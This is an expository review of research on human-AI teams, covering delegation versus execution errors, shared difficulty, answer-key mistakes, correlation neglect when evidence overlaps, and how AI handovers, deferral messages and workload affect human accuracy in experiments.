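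A team can sometimes gain even when the two parties' errors overlap heavily. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a limit on the correlation between the parties' errors, above which a team that uses their confidence to choose between their answers can't outperform both. The limit is 0.8 for parties that are each right 80% of the time. Perfect delegation would still gain 1.6 points at a correlation of 0.9, because each party would be the only one right on 1.6% of items. The correlations Shi and colleagues measured are far below 0.8, which suggests their teams failed mainly because they couldn't identify the right items to send to people.

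### The same choices, a different split

Shared difficulty can change the balance of delegation and execution errors even if no one behaves differently. Suppose a person is right on 70 of 100 items and an AI on 80, and a manager assigns each item by tossing a coin. The team gets 75 items right on average, whichever items the person and the AI fail on. If their errors are independent, both fail on six items, and the team's 25 errors are 19 delegation errors and six execution errors. If both fail on 14 items, the team still makes 25 errors on average, but 11 are delegation errors and 14 are execution errors.

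Comparing each team with random assignment on its own batch shows that neither manager assigned work any better than chance. Comparing only the delegation errors would wrongly suggest that the manager of the second batch was much better at assigning work.

The photograph experiment shows the same shift on a smaller scale. The people who could delegate scored 74.0%, leaving 26 points of error. With the actual ceiling, 15.9 of those points are delegation errors and 10.1 are execution errors. If there had been no shared difficulty and the score had stayed the same, the split would have been 19.5 points of delegation errors and 6.5 of execution errors.

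### Delegating what you are unsure of

Fügener and colleagues' rule is to keep only the items you are certain about, because handing over an item you would get wrong can't lower the score. But a person who is unsure knows at most that their chance of success is low, not that they would get the item wrong.

Suppose a person has a 0.4 chance of labelling a blurred photograph correctly and the AI has a 0.3 chance. If the rule is to hand over any item the person will probably get wrong, they should hand this one over. Over 100 such photographs, the person would get 40 right and the AI would get 30, so following the rule loses ten correct answers. If their errors are independent, the AI gets 18 of the 60 photographs that the person would have got wrong, but it misses 28 of the 40 that they would have got right. Handing over only the 60 would lose no correct answers, but the person can't tell which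 ones they are.

What matters is the difference between the two parties' chances. The best score possible by the odds standard can be written as:

*E[max(pH, pA)] = (h + a)/2 + E|pH − pA|/2*

The first term is what delegating by coin toss would achieve, and the second is half the average gap between the human's and the AI's chances of success. An item on which both have the same chance adds nothing to that gap, no matter how hard it is or how unsure the person feels.

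The rule can do badly on a batch with equal numbers of three kinds of photograph. The person feels sure only about the clear photographs.

| Kind of photograph | Person's chance | AI's chance | Under the rule | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.95 | Keep | Hand over |
| Rare breed | 0.60 | 0.90 | Hand over | Hand over |
| Blurred | 0.40 | 0.30 | Hand over | Keep |
| Team accuracy | | | 70% | 75% |

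The AI alone would score about 72%, so the team does worse than the AI alone when the person follows the rule. Under the best allocation, the person keeps only the photographs they are least sure about.

The rule works much less well when the same photographs are hard for both the person and the AI. If the AI were equally likely to be right on every photograph, the person could hand over the ones where their own chance of being right was lower than the AI's. When difficulty is shared, this comparison is less reliable because the AI's accuracy drops on the same photographs that make the person unsure, as it seems to have done when Fügener and colleagues enforced the rule.

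An AI that delegates can run into the same problem. Xu and colleagues selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and used 122 of them for testing. The model answered 37.7% of these correctly, so its low confidence was justified, but people answered only 28.4% correctly. Delegating all these questions to people would have lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points. On 47% of the questions, neither the model nor the majority of people had the right answer. Inception v3, by contrast, gained so much from delegating because people did much better than it did on the photographs it was unsure about.

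Instead of using the rule, a delegator who keeps records can compare how often each party was right at each level of confidence, and hand over items only at the levels where the other party did better.

### Choosing the better answer or finding a new one

If a person and an AI would both get an item wrong, assigning it to either one won't produce a correct answer, but they might find one together by exchanging answers. Hemmer and colleagues therefore divide the loss of the stronger party working alone into two parts. The *inherent potential* is the part the team could remove by picking the better of the two individual answers on every item. The *collaborative potential* is the rest, which the team could remove only by reaching an answer better than both.

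In the 25-item example mentioned at the start, the AI gets 13 items wrong and the human gets 15 wrong. The AI is the stronger party, so its 13 errors make up the total potential. The human could correct eight of them, which make up the inherent potential. Both get the other five wrong, and those are the collaborative potential.

The team makes nine errors, two of them on items that the AI gets right when working alone. The table shows where the nine errors fall, assuming that the human gets those two items wrong when working alone.

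| Who gets it right alone | Items | Team right | Team wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the human | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Only the AI | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Neither | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 16 | 9 |

The team makes four fewer errors than the AI, which is 31% of the possible reduction of 13. Three of the four come from using the human's right answers. Hemmer and colleagues credit the remaining one to collaboration, because the team found three new right answers and lost two that the AI had given.

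This last figure combines different events. A team can lose one of the AI's right answers by inventing a new wrong answer or by choosing the human's wrong answer, which is an adoption error. A negative collaborative effect therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the exchange produced new wrong answers.

The example is also unusually favourable. If the errors were independent, the human and the AI would both fail on about eight of the 25 items, but here both fail on only five. Kappa is −0.45, far below the mostly positive values researchers have measured.

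#### House prices

In their first experiment, Hemmer and colleagues had an AI estimate the prices of 15 houses from their address, size and number of rooms. All 101 participants saw the same details, and 48 also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have. Participants made their own estimate, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one.

| Average per house | Without photograph | With photograph |
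|---|---|---|
| Person's error | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| AI's error | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team's error | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Collaborative potential | $120,085 | $101,110 |
| Inherent gain achieved | $14,468 | $27,860 |
| Collaborative effect | −$11,483 | −$12,789 |

With the photograph, about $19,000 of potential shifted from collaborative to inherent, because people beat the AI more often or by a larger margin. Participants also achieved 45% of the inherent potential, compared with 34% without the photograph. Only the teams with photographs did significantly better than the AI alone.

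When a human and an AI estimate a price, they can reach a new joint answer without any new insight. If one estimate is too high and the other too low, a number between them can be closer to the truth than either. But the negative collaborative effects show that participants lost more accuracy by departing from the AI's estimate than they gained from such improvements.

#### Two AIs with different weaknesses

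The second experiment varied shared difficulty more directly. Hemmer and colleagues trained one image classifier normally and added people's answers to the training of another, to make it better at images people find hard. They chose 15 noisy photographs on which each classifier made four mistakes. The 144 participants labelled the photographs alone before seeing one classifier's answers.

| Error rate (%) | Ordinary AI | AI trained to complement people |
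|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 30.0 | 29.5 |
| AI alone | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Both wrong | 20.3 | 1.9 |
| Team | 24.7 | 14.6 |

Human accuracy and AI accuracy each barely differed between the two conditions, but kappa calculated from these figures was about 0.60 with the ordinary AI and −0.30 with the other AI. Reducing the overlap raised the team's gain over its AI from 1.9 to 12.1 points.

The team with the complementary AI also made more avoidable errors. Subtracting the both-wrong share from the team's error rate leaves at least 4.5 percentage points of other errors with the ordinary AI and at least 12.8 with the complementary one. The team with the complementary AI performed much better overall, but by this measure alone it looks worse at choosing between answers because it had many more items on which the choice mattered.

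Hemmer and colleagues report that participants achieved 89% of the inherent potential with the complementary AI, compared with 58% with the ordinary one. These percentages count only the gains on photographs that the AI got wrong and participants had got right. With the complementary AI, participants gained 22.0 points on those photographs but lost a net 9.9 points on the others, mainly by rejecting the AI's correct answers. Their net gain was about 49% of the inherent potential, compared with 30% with the ordinary AI.

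The choice of photographs probably made the difference between the two AIs larger than it would be in practice. On the full set of test images, the complementary AI was wrong 33.8% of the time and the ordinary one 26.7%. Training an AI to differ from people can reduce its accuracy, and a team benefits only if choosing well between the human and the AI more than makes up for that loss.

### When the answer key is wrong

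Some items that both the human and the AI appear to get wrong are not hard but mislabeled. If a photograph of a husky is labeled "malamute" and both answer "husky", the result counts as an execution error, even though neither a better AI nor a better-trained person would remove it.

A few mistakes in the answer key can account for a large part of the items that both the person and the AI appear to get wrong. Suppose that, on a set of yes-or-no questions, the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, and their errors are independent. Both are then wrong on 2% of the questions. If a random 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, both will appear to be wrong on 5.5% of the questions, and nearly two-thirds of those will be questions that both got right. The mistakes in the key will also raise kappa from zero to about 0.15.

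As the person and the AI become more accurate, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of the items on which both are marked wrong. If the person were right 95% of the time and the AI 99%, about 99% of those items would be errors in the key.

A wrong answer key can also create false delegation errors. If only the AI gets a yes-or-no question right but the key is wrong, the person's answer is marked right and the AI's wrong, so a delegator who sent the question to the AI appears to have made the wrong choice.

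Careful checking doesn't catch every mistake. Van Noord and Voors manually removed puzzles with obvious alternative answers, but when they later examined answers marked wrong, they found seven puzzles with valid alternatives they had missed, which they added to the key. Seven is substantial when the best model misses only about 22 of the 200 test puzzles. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets with label accuracy of at least 90%, so if every dataset only just met that standard, wrong labels could account for up to 10 of the 22 percentage points of items that both the human and the AI got wrong.

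Both-wrong items where the human and the AI gave the same answer are a good place to look for mistakes in the answer key. With ten possible labels, two parties picking wrong labels at random would agree only one time in nine. Agreement doesn't prove that the key is wrong, however, since both may mistake a husky for a malamute. Whoever rechecks the key should also sample items from the other rows of the four-outcome table, because correcting only the both-wrong items can raise the parties' scores but never lower them, and it leaves the false delegation errors in place.

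Disagreement among people can also be a sign of unreliable labels. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* recommends using agreement between human graders to check label quality, but not to predict which questions a model will find hard. There is some evidence that the labels for Fügener and colleagues' photographs were sound, because one of the 149 people who worked without AI matched all 100 of them. That would be unlikely if several labels were plainly wrong, unless the person looked up the answers.

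## When human and AI rely on the same evidence

A person and an AI can also make the same mistake because the same evidence misleads them. For example, a fold of skin on a chest X-ray can look like a collapsed lung. If a radiologist and an AI both report a collapsed lung, the second opinion adds little to the first, because both are based on the same line on the image.

*Evidence overlap* is the share of the AI's evidence about an item that the human already has. An item can be hard for both parties without any overlap. Suppose a doctor examines a patient while an AI reads only the blood test, and the disease is at an early stage that barely shows in either the exam or the test. The doctor can still treat the AI's result as new information, unlike the radiologist, who already has the AI's evidence. A four-outcome table can't distinguish shared difficulty from evidence overlap, because both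 raise the share of items that both parties get wrong.

### A model with shared cues

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model a person and an AI who each hold *cues* about a yes-or-no question. For a physics question, a cue might be a relevant principle or a telling detail in the wording. Each cue points towards the right answer on average but can mislead. The model has four main quantities:

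- *Capability* (τH for the person, τA for the AI) is the number of cues a party holds multiplied by how informative each cue is.
- *Overlap* (λ) is the share of the AI's cues that the person also holds.
- *Awareness* (α) is the fraction of that overlap that the person allows for, from 0 to 1.
- *Trust* (β) is a further multiplier on the AI's evidence. At 1, the person neither discounts nor inflates it.

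If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, a party working alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Each party sums up its cues as log-odds, which are positive if the cues favour "yes". The person multiplies their own log-odds by a weight wH and the AI's by a weight wA, adds the two, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. The team's accuracy is then:

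*accuracy = Φ( (wH τH + wA τA) / √(2(wH² τH + wA² τA + 2 wH wA τA λ)) )*

The last term under the root grows with the overlap, because a misleading cue that both parties hold enters the total twice. The weights depend on awareness and trust:

*wH = (τH − τA α λ) / (τH − τA α² λ²)*

*wA = β τH (1 − α λ) / (τH − τA α² λ²)*

These weights give the best possible accuracy when awareness and trust are both 1. When awareness is zero, wH is 1 and wA is β, however much the evidence overlaps. Economists call the mistake of ignoring this overlap *correlation neglect*.

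A more capable AI doesn't necessarily overlap less with the person. If it picks up extra cues at random from the same pool, the expected share of its cues that the person also holds stays the same. Someone who holds 30 of the 100 cues in a subject will, on average, hold 30% of the AI's cues, whether the AI has 20 or 80. But two AIs trained on different material can overlap with the same person to different degrees.

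### Losing accuracy without anyone misjudging

Suppose the person and the AI both have a capability of 2, so each alone is right 84.1% of the time. Suppose also that the person knows how much their evidence overlaps and weights it perfectly. The table shows how the team does at three levels of overlap, with its errors classified by the outcome standard.

| Overlap (λ) | Team accuracy (%) | Both parties wrong (%) | One party right, but the team chose the other (%) |
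|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 87.6 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 84.1 | 15.9 | 0 |

The team does eight points worse with full overlap, although both parties are as capable as before and neither makes a mistake in weighing the evidence. At an overlap of 0.5, half of the team's errors count as delegation errors when judged by outcome, because one party had the right answer. Under the information standard, all of them are execution errors, because the person saw both sets of log-odds and made the best choice possible with them.

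Some of this loss arises because the AI gives only its conclusion. If it listed its cues, the person could avoid counting shared cues twice. At an overlap of 0.5, the two would then have a joint capability of 3 and be right 89.0% of the time, compared with 87.6% when the AI gives only its conclusion.

An AI's accuracy therefore doesn't show how much it can add. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, an earlier theoretical paper by the same team (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), defines AI's *marginal value* as the improvement its information would bring to a person who used it perfectly. An accurate AI that repeats what the person already knows has almost no marginal value. The marginal value can also exceed what the AI's information is worth alone. For example, if a disease is very rare, the doctor's evidence and the AI's might each be too weak to justify treatment, but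 strong enough when combined.

### Counting the same cues twice

Correlation neglect can make a person less accurate with an AI than without one. Suppose a person has 40 cues and the AI has ten, nine of which the person also has. If each cue adds 0.05 to capability, the person's capability is 2, the AI's is 0.5 and the overlap is 0.9. The person alone is right 84.1% of the time and the AI alone 69.1%.

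Only one of the AI's cues is new, so its judgment deserves little weight. The ideal weight on its log-odds is about 0.13, which brings the team's accuracy to 84.2%. A person who treats all of the AI's evidence as new gives it a weight of 1. They count nine of their own cues twice and the other 31 once, and their accuracy drops to about 83.1%. At this overlap, the AI would need to be right about 81% of the time on its own before its help did more good than harm.

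When the human and the AI are equally capable, double-counting their shared evidence makes the person overconfident but doesn't change their answers. The ideal weights are equal in this case, and a person who neglects the overlap also uses equal weights. With an overlap of 0.5, the person's log-odds are 1.5 times as large as they should be, so they feel 89% sure when 80% is justified.

Kong and colleagues work out when a person who neglects the overlap should work with the AI, work alone or leave the question to the AI. The table applies their formulas to a person with a capability of 2. The team does best between the two thresholds.

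| Overlap | Trust | Person alone is best if AI accuracy is below | AI alone is best if its accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | never | 89.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.285 | never | 87.0% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.285 | 70.8% | 84.6% |

Low trust protects people from a weak AI that mostly repeats what they know, but it also means a strong AI working alone will outperform the team sooner. Someone with perfect awareness and trust would never do worse than either party alone.

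### The cost of neglect and the cost of undertrust

Kong and colleagues divide the gap between the best possible accuracy and the team's actual accuracy into two parts:

*cost of neglect = best accuracy − accuracy with the person's awareness and a trust of 1*

*cost of undertrust = accuracy with the person's awareness and a trust of 1 − actual accuracy*

The cost of neglect and the cost of undertrust always add up to the whole gap, but the split could change if awareness were corrected before trust. The cost of neglect can't be negative, because no one can beat the best possible accuracy. The cost of undertrust can be negative unless trust is at most 1 and the AI is at least as capable as the person.

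The earlier examples show why the second condition matters. With equal capabilities of 2 and an overlap of 0.5, someone with no awareness and a trust of 0.285 is right 86.4% of the time. They lose about 1.2 points of accuracy, all from undertrust. If the person with 40 cues also has no awareness but a trust of 0.25, neglect lowers their accuracy by 1.06 points and undertrust raises it by 1.03. Their two mistakes almost cancel, so teaching them only to trust the AI more would make them about a point less accurate.

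Kong and colleagues suggest that trust underlies what Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and awareness what they call discrimination loss. The match is loose, because undertrust can also lead people to follow the AI on the wrong items. Suppose the person and the AI disagree on two questions and share no evidence. On the first, the AI's log-odds for its answer are 5 and the person's for the opposite answer are 3, so the AI has an 88% chance of being right. On the second, the log-odds are 1 and 0.4, and the AI's chance is 65%. A person with a trust of 0.5 halves the AI's log-odds to 2.5 and 0.5, so they keep their own answer on the first question and follow the AI on the second. They would have done better to follow the AI on the first and keep their own answer on the second.

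### A test with GPT-4o and Llama

Kong and colleagues estimated trust and overlap using data from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), an experiment in which people recruited online answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. One group first answered alone and stated their confidence, then chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. Kong and colleagues analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people in this group, using only chats where the AI recommended a definite answer. These people were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with the AI.

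| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone (%) | 88.4 | 78.7 |
| Team (%) | 85.1 | 79.5 |
| Team wrong although the AI recommended the right answer (%) | 7.7 | 6.4 |
| Change under a simulated rule for choosing answers (points) | +2.6 | −1.4 |

GPT-4o alone clearly beat its team (p = 0.002), while the gap between Llama and its team could easily be due to chance. With GPT-4o, just over half of the team's errors were adoption errors, in which the worker received the right answer but didn't use it. With Llama, about a third were. Workers seem to have treated the two AIs alike. They gained more from GPT-4o mainly because it was right more often.

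Kong and colleagues estimate workers' trust in the AI at 0.285, where a rational person's would be 1. They call this undertrust, but part of it may come from missing information. They measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it answered each question correctly in about 50 attempts. Workers saw only one conversation, so they couldn't tell a question that GPT-4o would get right every time from one it would get right only half the time, and couldn't weight its answers accordingly. By the information standard, the part of the loss caused by this missing information isn't the workers' mistake.

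The simulated rule had the same advantage over the workers. Whenever a worker's first answer differed from the AI's, the rule chose the one more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, it chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, while the workers did so in 70%. The rule raised accuracy by 2.6 points, but always using GPT-4o's answer would have raised it by 3.3.

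With Llama, the rule did worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers being able to read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule did not take into account. Chang and colleagues also found that people sometimes noticed mistakes in an AI's reasoning, and Llama made more of them.

### How well the data measure overlap

The estimated overlap was 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and zero in moral reasoning. Kong and colleagues take the higher figure in mathematics as a sign that people and AI use similar methods there. But the estimate measures shared difficulty, because it is based on whether people and the AI usually got the same questions right. The mathematics questions ranged from elementary school to college level, while the physics and moral questions each came from a single set. College questions could be harder than elementary ones for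 both people and AI even if the two had no evidence in common.

A second method infers overlap from how workers weighted the AI's answers. It gives an overlap with people of 0.478 for GPT-4o and 0.365 for Llama, compared with 0.071 and 0.127 under the first method, so the ranking of the two AIs is also reversed. The 0.478 estimate can't be right within the model. Kong and colleagues estimate a capability of about 0.4 for the workers and 2.0 for GPT-4o, so the two would share more than twice as much evidence as the workers have in total.

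Estimates of awareness are also uncertain. One method gives 0.315 and the other gives 1, the highest value allowed. Kong and colleagues attribute this uncertainty to the small overlap. With an overlap of 0.1 and the capabilities above, a worker with full awareness would give GPT-4o's evidence only about 5% less weight than a worker with no awareness would. The fully aware worker would give their own evidence nearly 50% less weight, but small differences in how the researchers measured that evidence can lead to very different estimates of awareness. Kong and colleagues reject the idea that workers had no awareness. However, one of their three arguments is that the overlap is above zero, which doesn't show that workers noticed it, and another relies on a result that is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048).

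The estimate of trust is more stable. The two methods give 0.285 and 0.254, and the estimate ranges from 0.22 to 0.37 under other ways of handling questions that the AI always got right or always got wrong.

The model also simplifies the task by treating questions as yes-or-no, while those in the experiment had four options. Its formula predicts 84% accuracy for GPT-4o alone, but the actual figure was 88.4%. Both AIs date from 2024 and are much weaker than current models.

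### Do radiologists treat the AI's reading as independent?

The best study of how experts handle overlapping evidence is an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had them assess past chest X-rays with and without predictions from CheXpert, a 2019 AI model that gives a probability for each condition. The researchers used the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

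CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. The predictions did influence them, since the average gap between their probabilities and CheXpert's shrank by 18%. Accuracy improved when CheXpert gave a condition a very low probability and fell when it gave an intermediate one. By contrast, seeing the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert didn't have, made the radiologists more accurate.

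To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared three models of how radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own reading, using cases that the same radiologist had assessed both with and without the AI. The model that fitted best, by a wide margin, assumes that radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. In this model, they give the prediction a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88.

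The weight of 0.26 on the AI is close to the ChatBench estimate of trust. Missing information is a less likely explanation here, because the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities. But the estimate depends on what the model assumes about radiologists' awareness of the overlap, and it doubles to 0.53 in the model where they fully allow for it.

Neglecting the overlap can even make a radiologist change their mind in the wrong direction. Suppose one in ten patients has a condition, and the AI gives a particular patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, this prediction is evidence for the condition. But suppose the radiologist has already seen a large shadow on the X-ray, and the AI usually gives 60% for X-rays with a shadow like that. The 30% is then a reason to become *less* worried, but a radiologist who treats the prediction as independent of the shadow becomes more worried.

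Agarwal and colleagues estimate that neglect leads radiologists to adjust their probabilities in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those assessments, the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the correct answer grew by 0.042 when they saw the AI's prediction, whereas ideal use of it would have reduced the gap by 0.085. Low trust alone can't explain this, because someone who only underweights good information still adjusts in the right direction. Given how the radiologists behaved, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction.

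Neglect fits better than two alternatives, but that doesn't prove that people reason this way. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 people to judge whether the person in a photograph was over 21, then showed them an AI's verdict and let them revise. People who were already confident barely changed their estimate when the AI agreed, and changed it most when the AI contradicted them. In a model like Agarwal and colleagues', near-certain beliefs should hardly move in either case.

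Two other rules predicted these revisions better, even when Kovach and colleagues dropped the assumption of independence. Under one rule, people keep their estimate if the AI agrees and move it partway towards 50% if it disagrees. Someone who does this never counts agreement twice. But the AI in this experiment gave only a verdict, while CheXpert gave probabilities, so radiologists may combine the evidence differently.

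Experience may change how much experts trust an AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at a hospital system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned when the AI was right or become used to deferring to it. The study didn't test whether they treated its findings as independent of their own. If they did, the extra trust is guaranteed to be harmless under Kong and colleagues' model only if the AI was at least as capable as the radiologists.

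## When delegation and execution affect each other

The counts so far assume that a person does equally well on an item no matter how it is assigned. Fügener and colleagues made the same assumption when they simulated an AI that delegates. The people whose answers they used didn't know that an AI might be choosing photographs for them. If people take more or less care over a photograph that an AI delegates to them, the simulated score of 87% is wrong.

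Mistakes can also affect later delegation. Someone who sees the AI fail on one item may stop delegating others that it would have got right.

### When an AI hands over the work

In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues tested this arrangement on 196 people recruited online. The task was to label distorted ImageNet photographs as one of 16 kinds of object. The AI combined a classifier with a second model that predicted whether a person would label a given photograph correctly. It passed a photograph to the person whenever the second model was more confident than the classifier.

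Each participant labelled 20 photographs. One group received photographs that the AI had passed on, and knew this. A second group received photographs from the same pool but was told nothing about the AI. A third group received a random selection from the whole test set.

| Group | Accuracy (%) | Self-efficacy (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on by the AI, people told | 84.5 | 5.29 |
| Passed on by the AI, people not told | 83.7 | 5.37 |
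| Random photographs | 67.1 | 4.63 |

The AI alone scored 75.8% on the whole test set but only 60% on the photographs it passed to people. When people labelled those photographs, the team scored 80.0%, better than either the AI or people alone. These figures imply that the AI passed on about 17% of the photographs.

The AI picked photographs that people tend to get right, so the group with random photographs had a harder set. The 17-point gap between the first and last groups therefore doesn't show that people do better on work because an AI gave it to them. Only the comparison between people who knew about the AI and people who didn't holds the kind of photograph constant. That difference was 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.93). But if the groups were about equal in size, the experiment could have missed a benefit of up to five points or a harm of up to three.

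Hemmer and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to *self-efficacy*, a person's belief that they can do the task. In their statistical model, people who knew about the AI labelled 3.4 more photographs correctly than people given random photographs, and self-efficacy accounts for about 0.5 of that difference. But doing well may have raised self-efficacy rather than the reverse, because participants rated it after finishing, when those who had labelled 20 easier photographs had good reason to feel capable.

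### Telling people that the AI declined a case

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) found that knowing about the handover mattered. They asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI had declined to decide on all 80 photographs, but participants didn't know it had declined on every one. With each photograph, they saw a note that the AI had deferred, its prediction, both or neither. The photographs rotated between these conditions, so differences in difficulty can't explain the results.

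People were right 61.9% of the time when they saw only the note and 58.4% when they saw neither message (p < 0.001). Bondi and colleagues didn't measure effort, but they suspect that people took the note as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. When the AI's prediction was wrong, seeing only that prediction lowered people's accuracy to 41.9%, compared with about 51% in the other conditions.

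The AI in this study would defer on 1% of all photographs, so the note's 3.5-point gain on those would raise the team's overall accuracy by only 0.035 points.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar message on 259 clinicians, and it seems to have done harm. The clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. They first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group saw the AI's predictions for all three conditions. The other group saw "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones.

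The table gives the results for the conditions on which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy (%) | 62 | 50 | 55 |
| Treated without need (%) | 40 | 55 | 41 |
| Needed treatment but missed (%) | 31 | 41 | 42 |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still missed more of the conditions that needed treatment than they did without AI. The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed conditions was statistically significant. All the clinicians in this group had first confirmed that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have read it as "no diagnosis" anyway, or that the predictions still on the screen drew attention away from the missing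 one. The second explanation couldn't apply to the wildlife photographs, which each had only one question. Tiredness may have contributed too, since the cases without AI always came first.

Clinicians who had used AI tools at work missed two points more with AI than without it, while the others missed 13 points more. This comparison was exploratory, and the groups differed in other ways. For example, the group that had used AI at work had more physicians.

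Suppose a clinician would have treated a patient correctly without AI but misses the condition after reading that the AI deferred. A four-outcome table of solo answers shows an item that the human gets right and that went to the human, yet the team got it wrong. The equation for the team's errors therefore needs two more terms:

*team errors = delegation errors + both-wrong items + right answers lost through the handover − right answers gained through it*

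The alternative is to collect people's answers under the conditions in which they will receive the work. The table then includes the effect of the handover, but it applies only to that arrangement.

### The mix and the amount of work

How cases are divided between an AI and a person also determines the mix of cases the person gets. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that AI systems that defer when unsure can send people a very lopsided mix. In one set of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the researchers set three deferral methods to pass on about a tenth of all X-rays, they passed on 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

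The researchers then asked 226 people to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People whose pictures were mostly of one kind, smooth or non-smooth, were less accurate on that kind than people with a more balanced set. This is surprising because research on visual search usually finds that people miss the rare kind. Pesenti and colleagues think their participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times, as students do when a multiple-choice test has too many Bs in a row. Their evidence for this explanation is exploratory.

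The amount of work people are given may also affect how well they do it. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, point out that existing deferral methods treat human accuracy as fixed. In their model, a person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls as the AI hands them more items. In one setting, it starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and then drops towards 50%. Their method tracks the person's workload and beat methods that ignore it, but the tests used simulated people with fatigue built in. The results show how to delegate if people tire this way, but they don't measure how quickly real people tire.

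If people tire as they take on more items, a team could lose accuracy by giving items to whichever party is better at them. Suppose a person gets 80% of 60 items right and the AI gets 60% of another 20 right. The team gets 48 + 12 = 60 right. If the person takes on those 20 as well and their accuracy drops to 74% across all 80, the team gets only 59.2 right. The person still gets 2.8 more right than the AI did on the extra 20, but 3.6 fewer right than before on the original 60.

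The decision to hand over 20 more items caused those 3.6 errors, even though they look like execution errors because the items stayed with the same person, who got them wrong. An item-by-item split can't show this, since it considers moving one item while everything else stays the same. Accounting for fatigue requires comparing whole allocations, each with the accuracy the person would have under it.

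### How mistakes on one task change delegation of another

Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied whether an AI's mistakes on one task affect how much people delegate on another. Their 611 participants predicted how much water two invented crops would need, given the sunshine, temperature and wind. For the easy crop, they learned that wind mattered most and temperature didn't matter. For the hard crop, they had to work out the pattern themselves.

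Participants first saw 20 past rounds with the AI's prediction and error for each crop, then made ten practice predictions with feedback. In the next ten rounds, which determined their pay, they could delegate either crop, both or neither without seeing the AI's prediction. Some participants had an AI that predicted both crops as well as anyone could, while others had one that did so for only one crop and made large errors on the other.

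Each crop's needs also included unpredictable noise, either small and constant or large and rare. The table shows how often people delegated a crop on which the AI was as good as possible.

| Crop delegated | Noise | AI good at both crops (%) | AI bad at the other crop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small, constant | 46 | 35 |
| Easy | Large, rare | 52 | 41 |
| Hard | Small, constant | 78 | 73 |
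| Hard | Large, rare | 71 | 82 |

When the AI made mistakes on the hard crop, people delegated predictions for the easy crop 11 percentage points less often. The AI's easy-crop predictions were off by about three units, while people's own were off by eight or nine. At those averages, the drop in delegation added roughly 0.6 to 0.7 units of error per prediction.

The AI's mistakes on the easy crop had a less consistent effect on the hard one. The fall from 78% to 73% could be due to chance, but the rise from 71% to 82% was significant and surprised the researchers. Participants in the group with the rise also reported more confidence in the AI's hard-crop predictions. Perhaps its poor results on the easy crop made its good results on the hard crop stand out.

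With large, rare noise, participants delegated less on the easy crop when the AI failed on the hard one, even though they judged its accuracy on the easy crop about equally well in both cases. They had already seen 30 rounds of its results on the easy crop, so its failure on a similar crop should have added little information. Erlei and colleagues caution that the crops were alike and that participants' "expertise" consisted of one hint, so real experts with very different tasks may behave differently.

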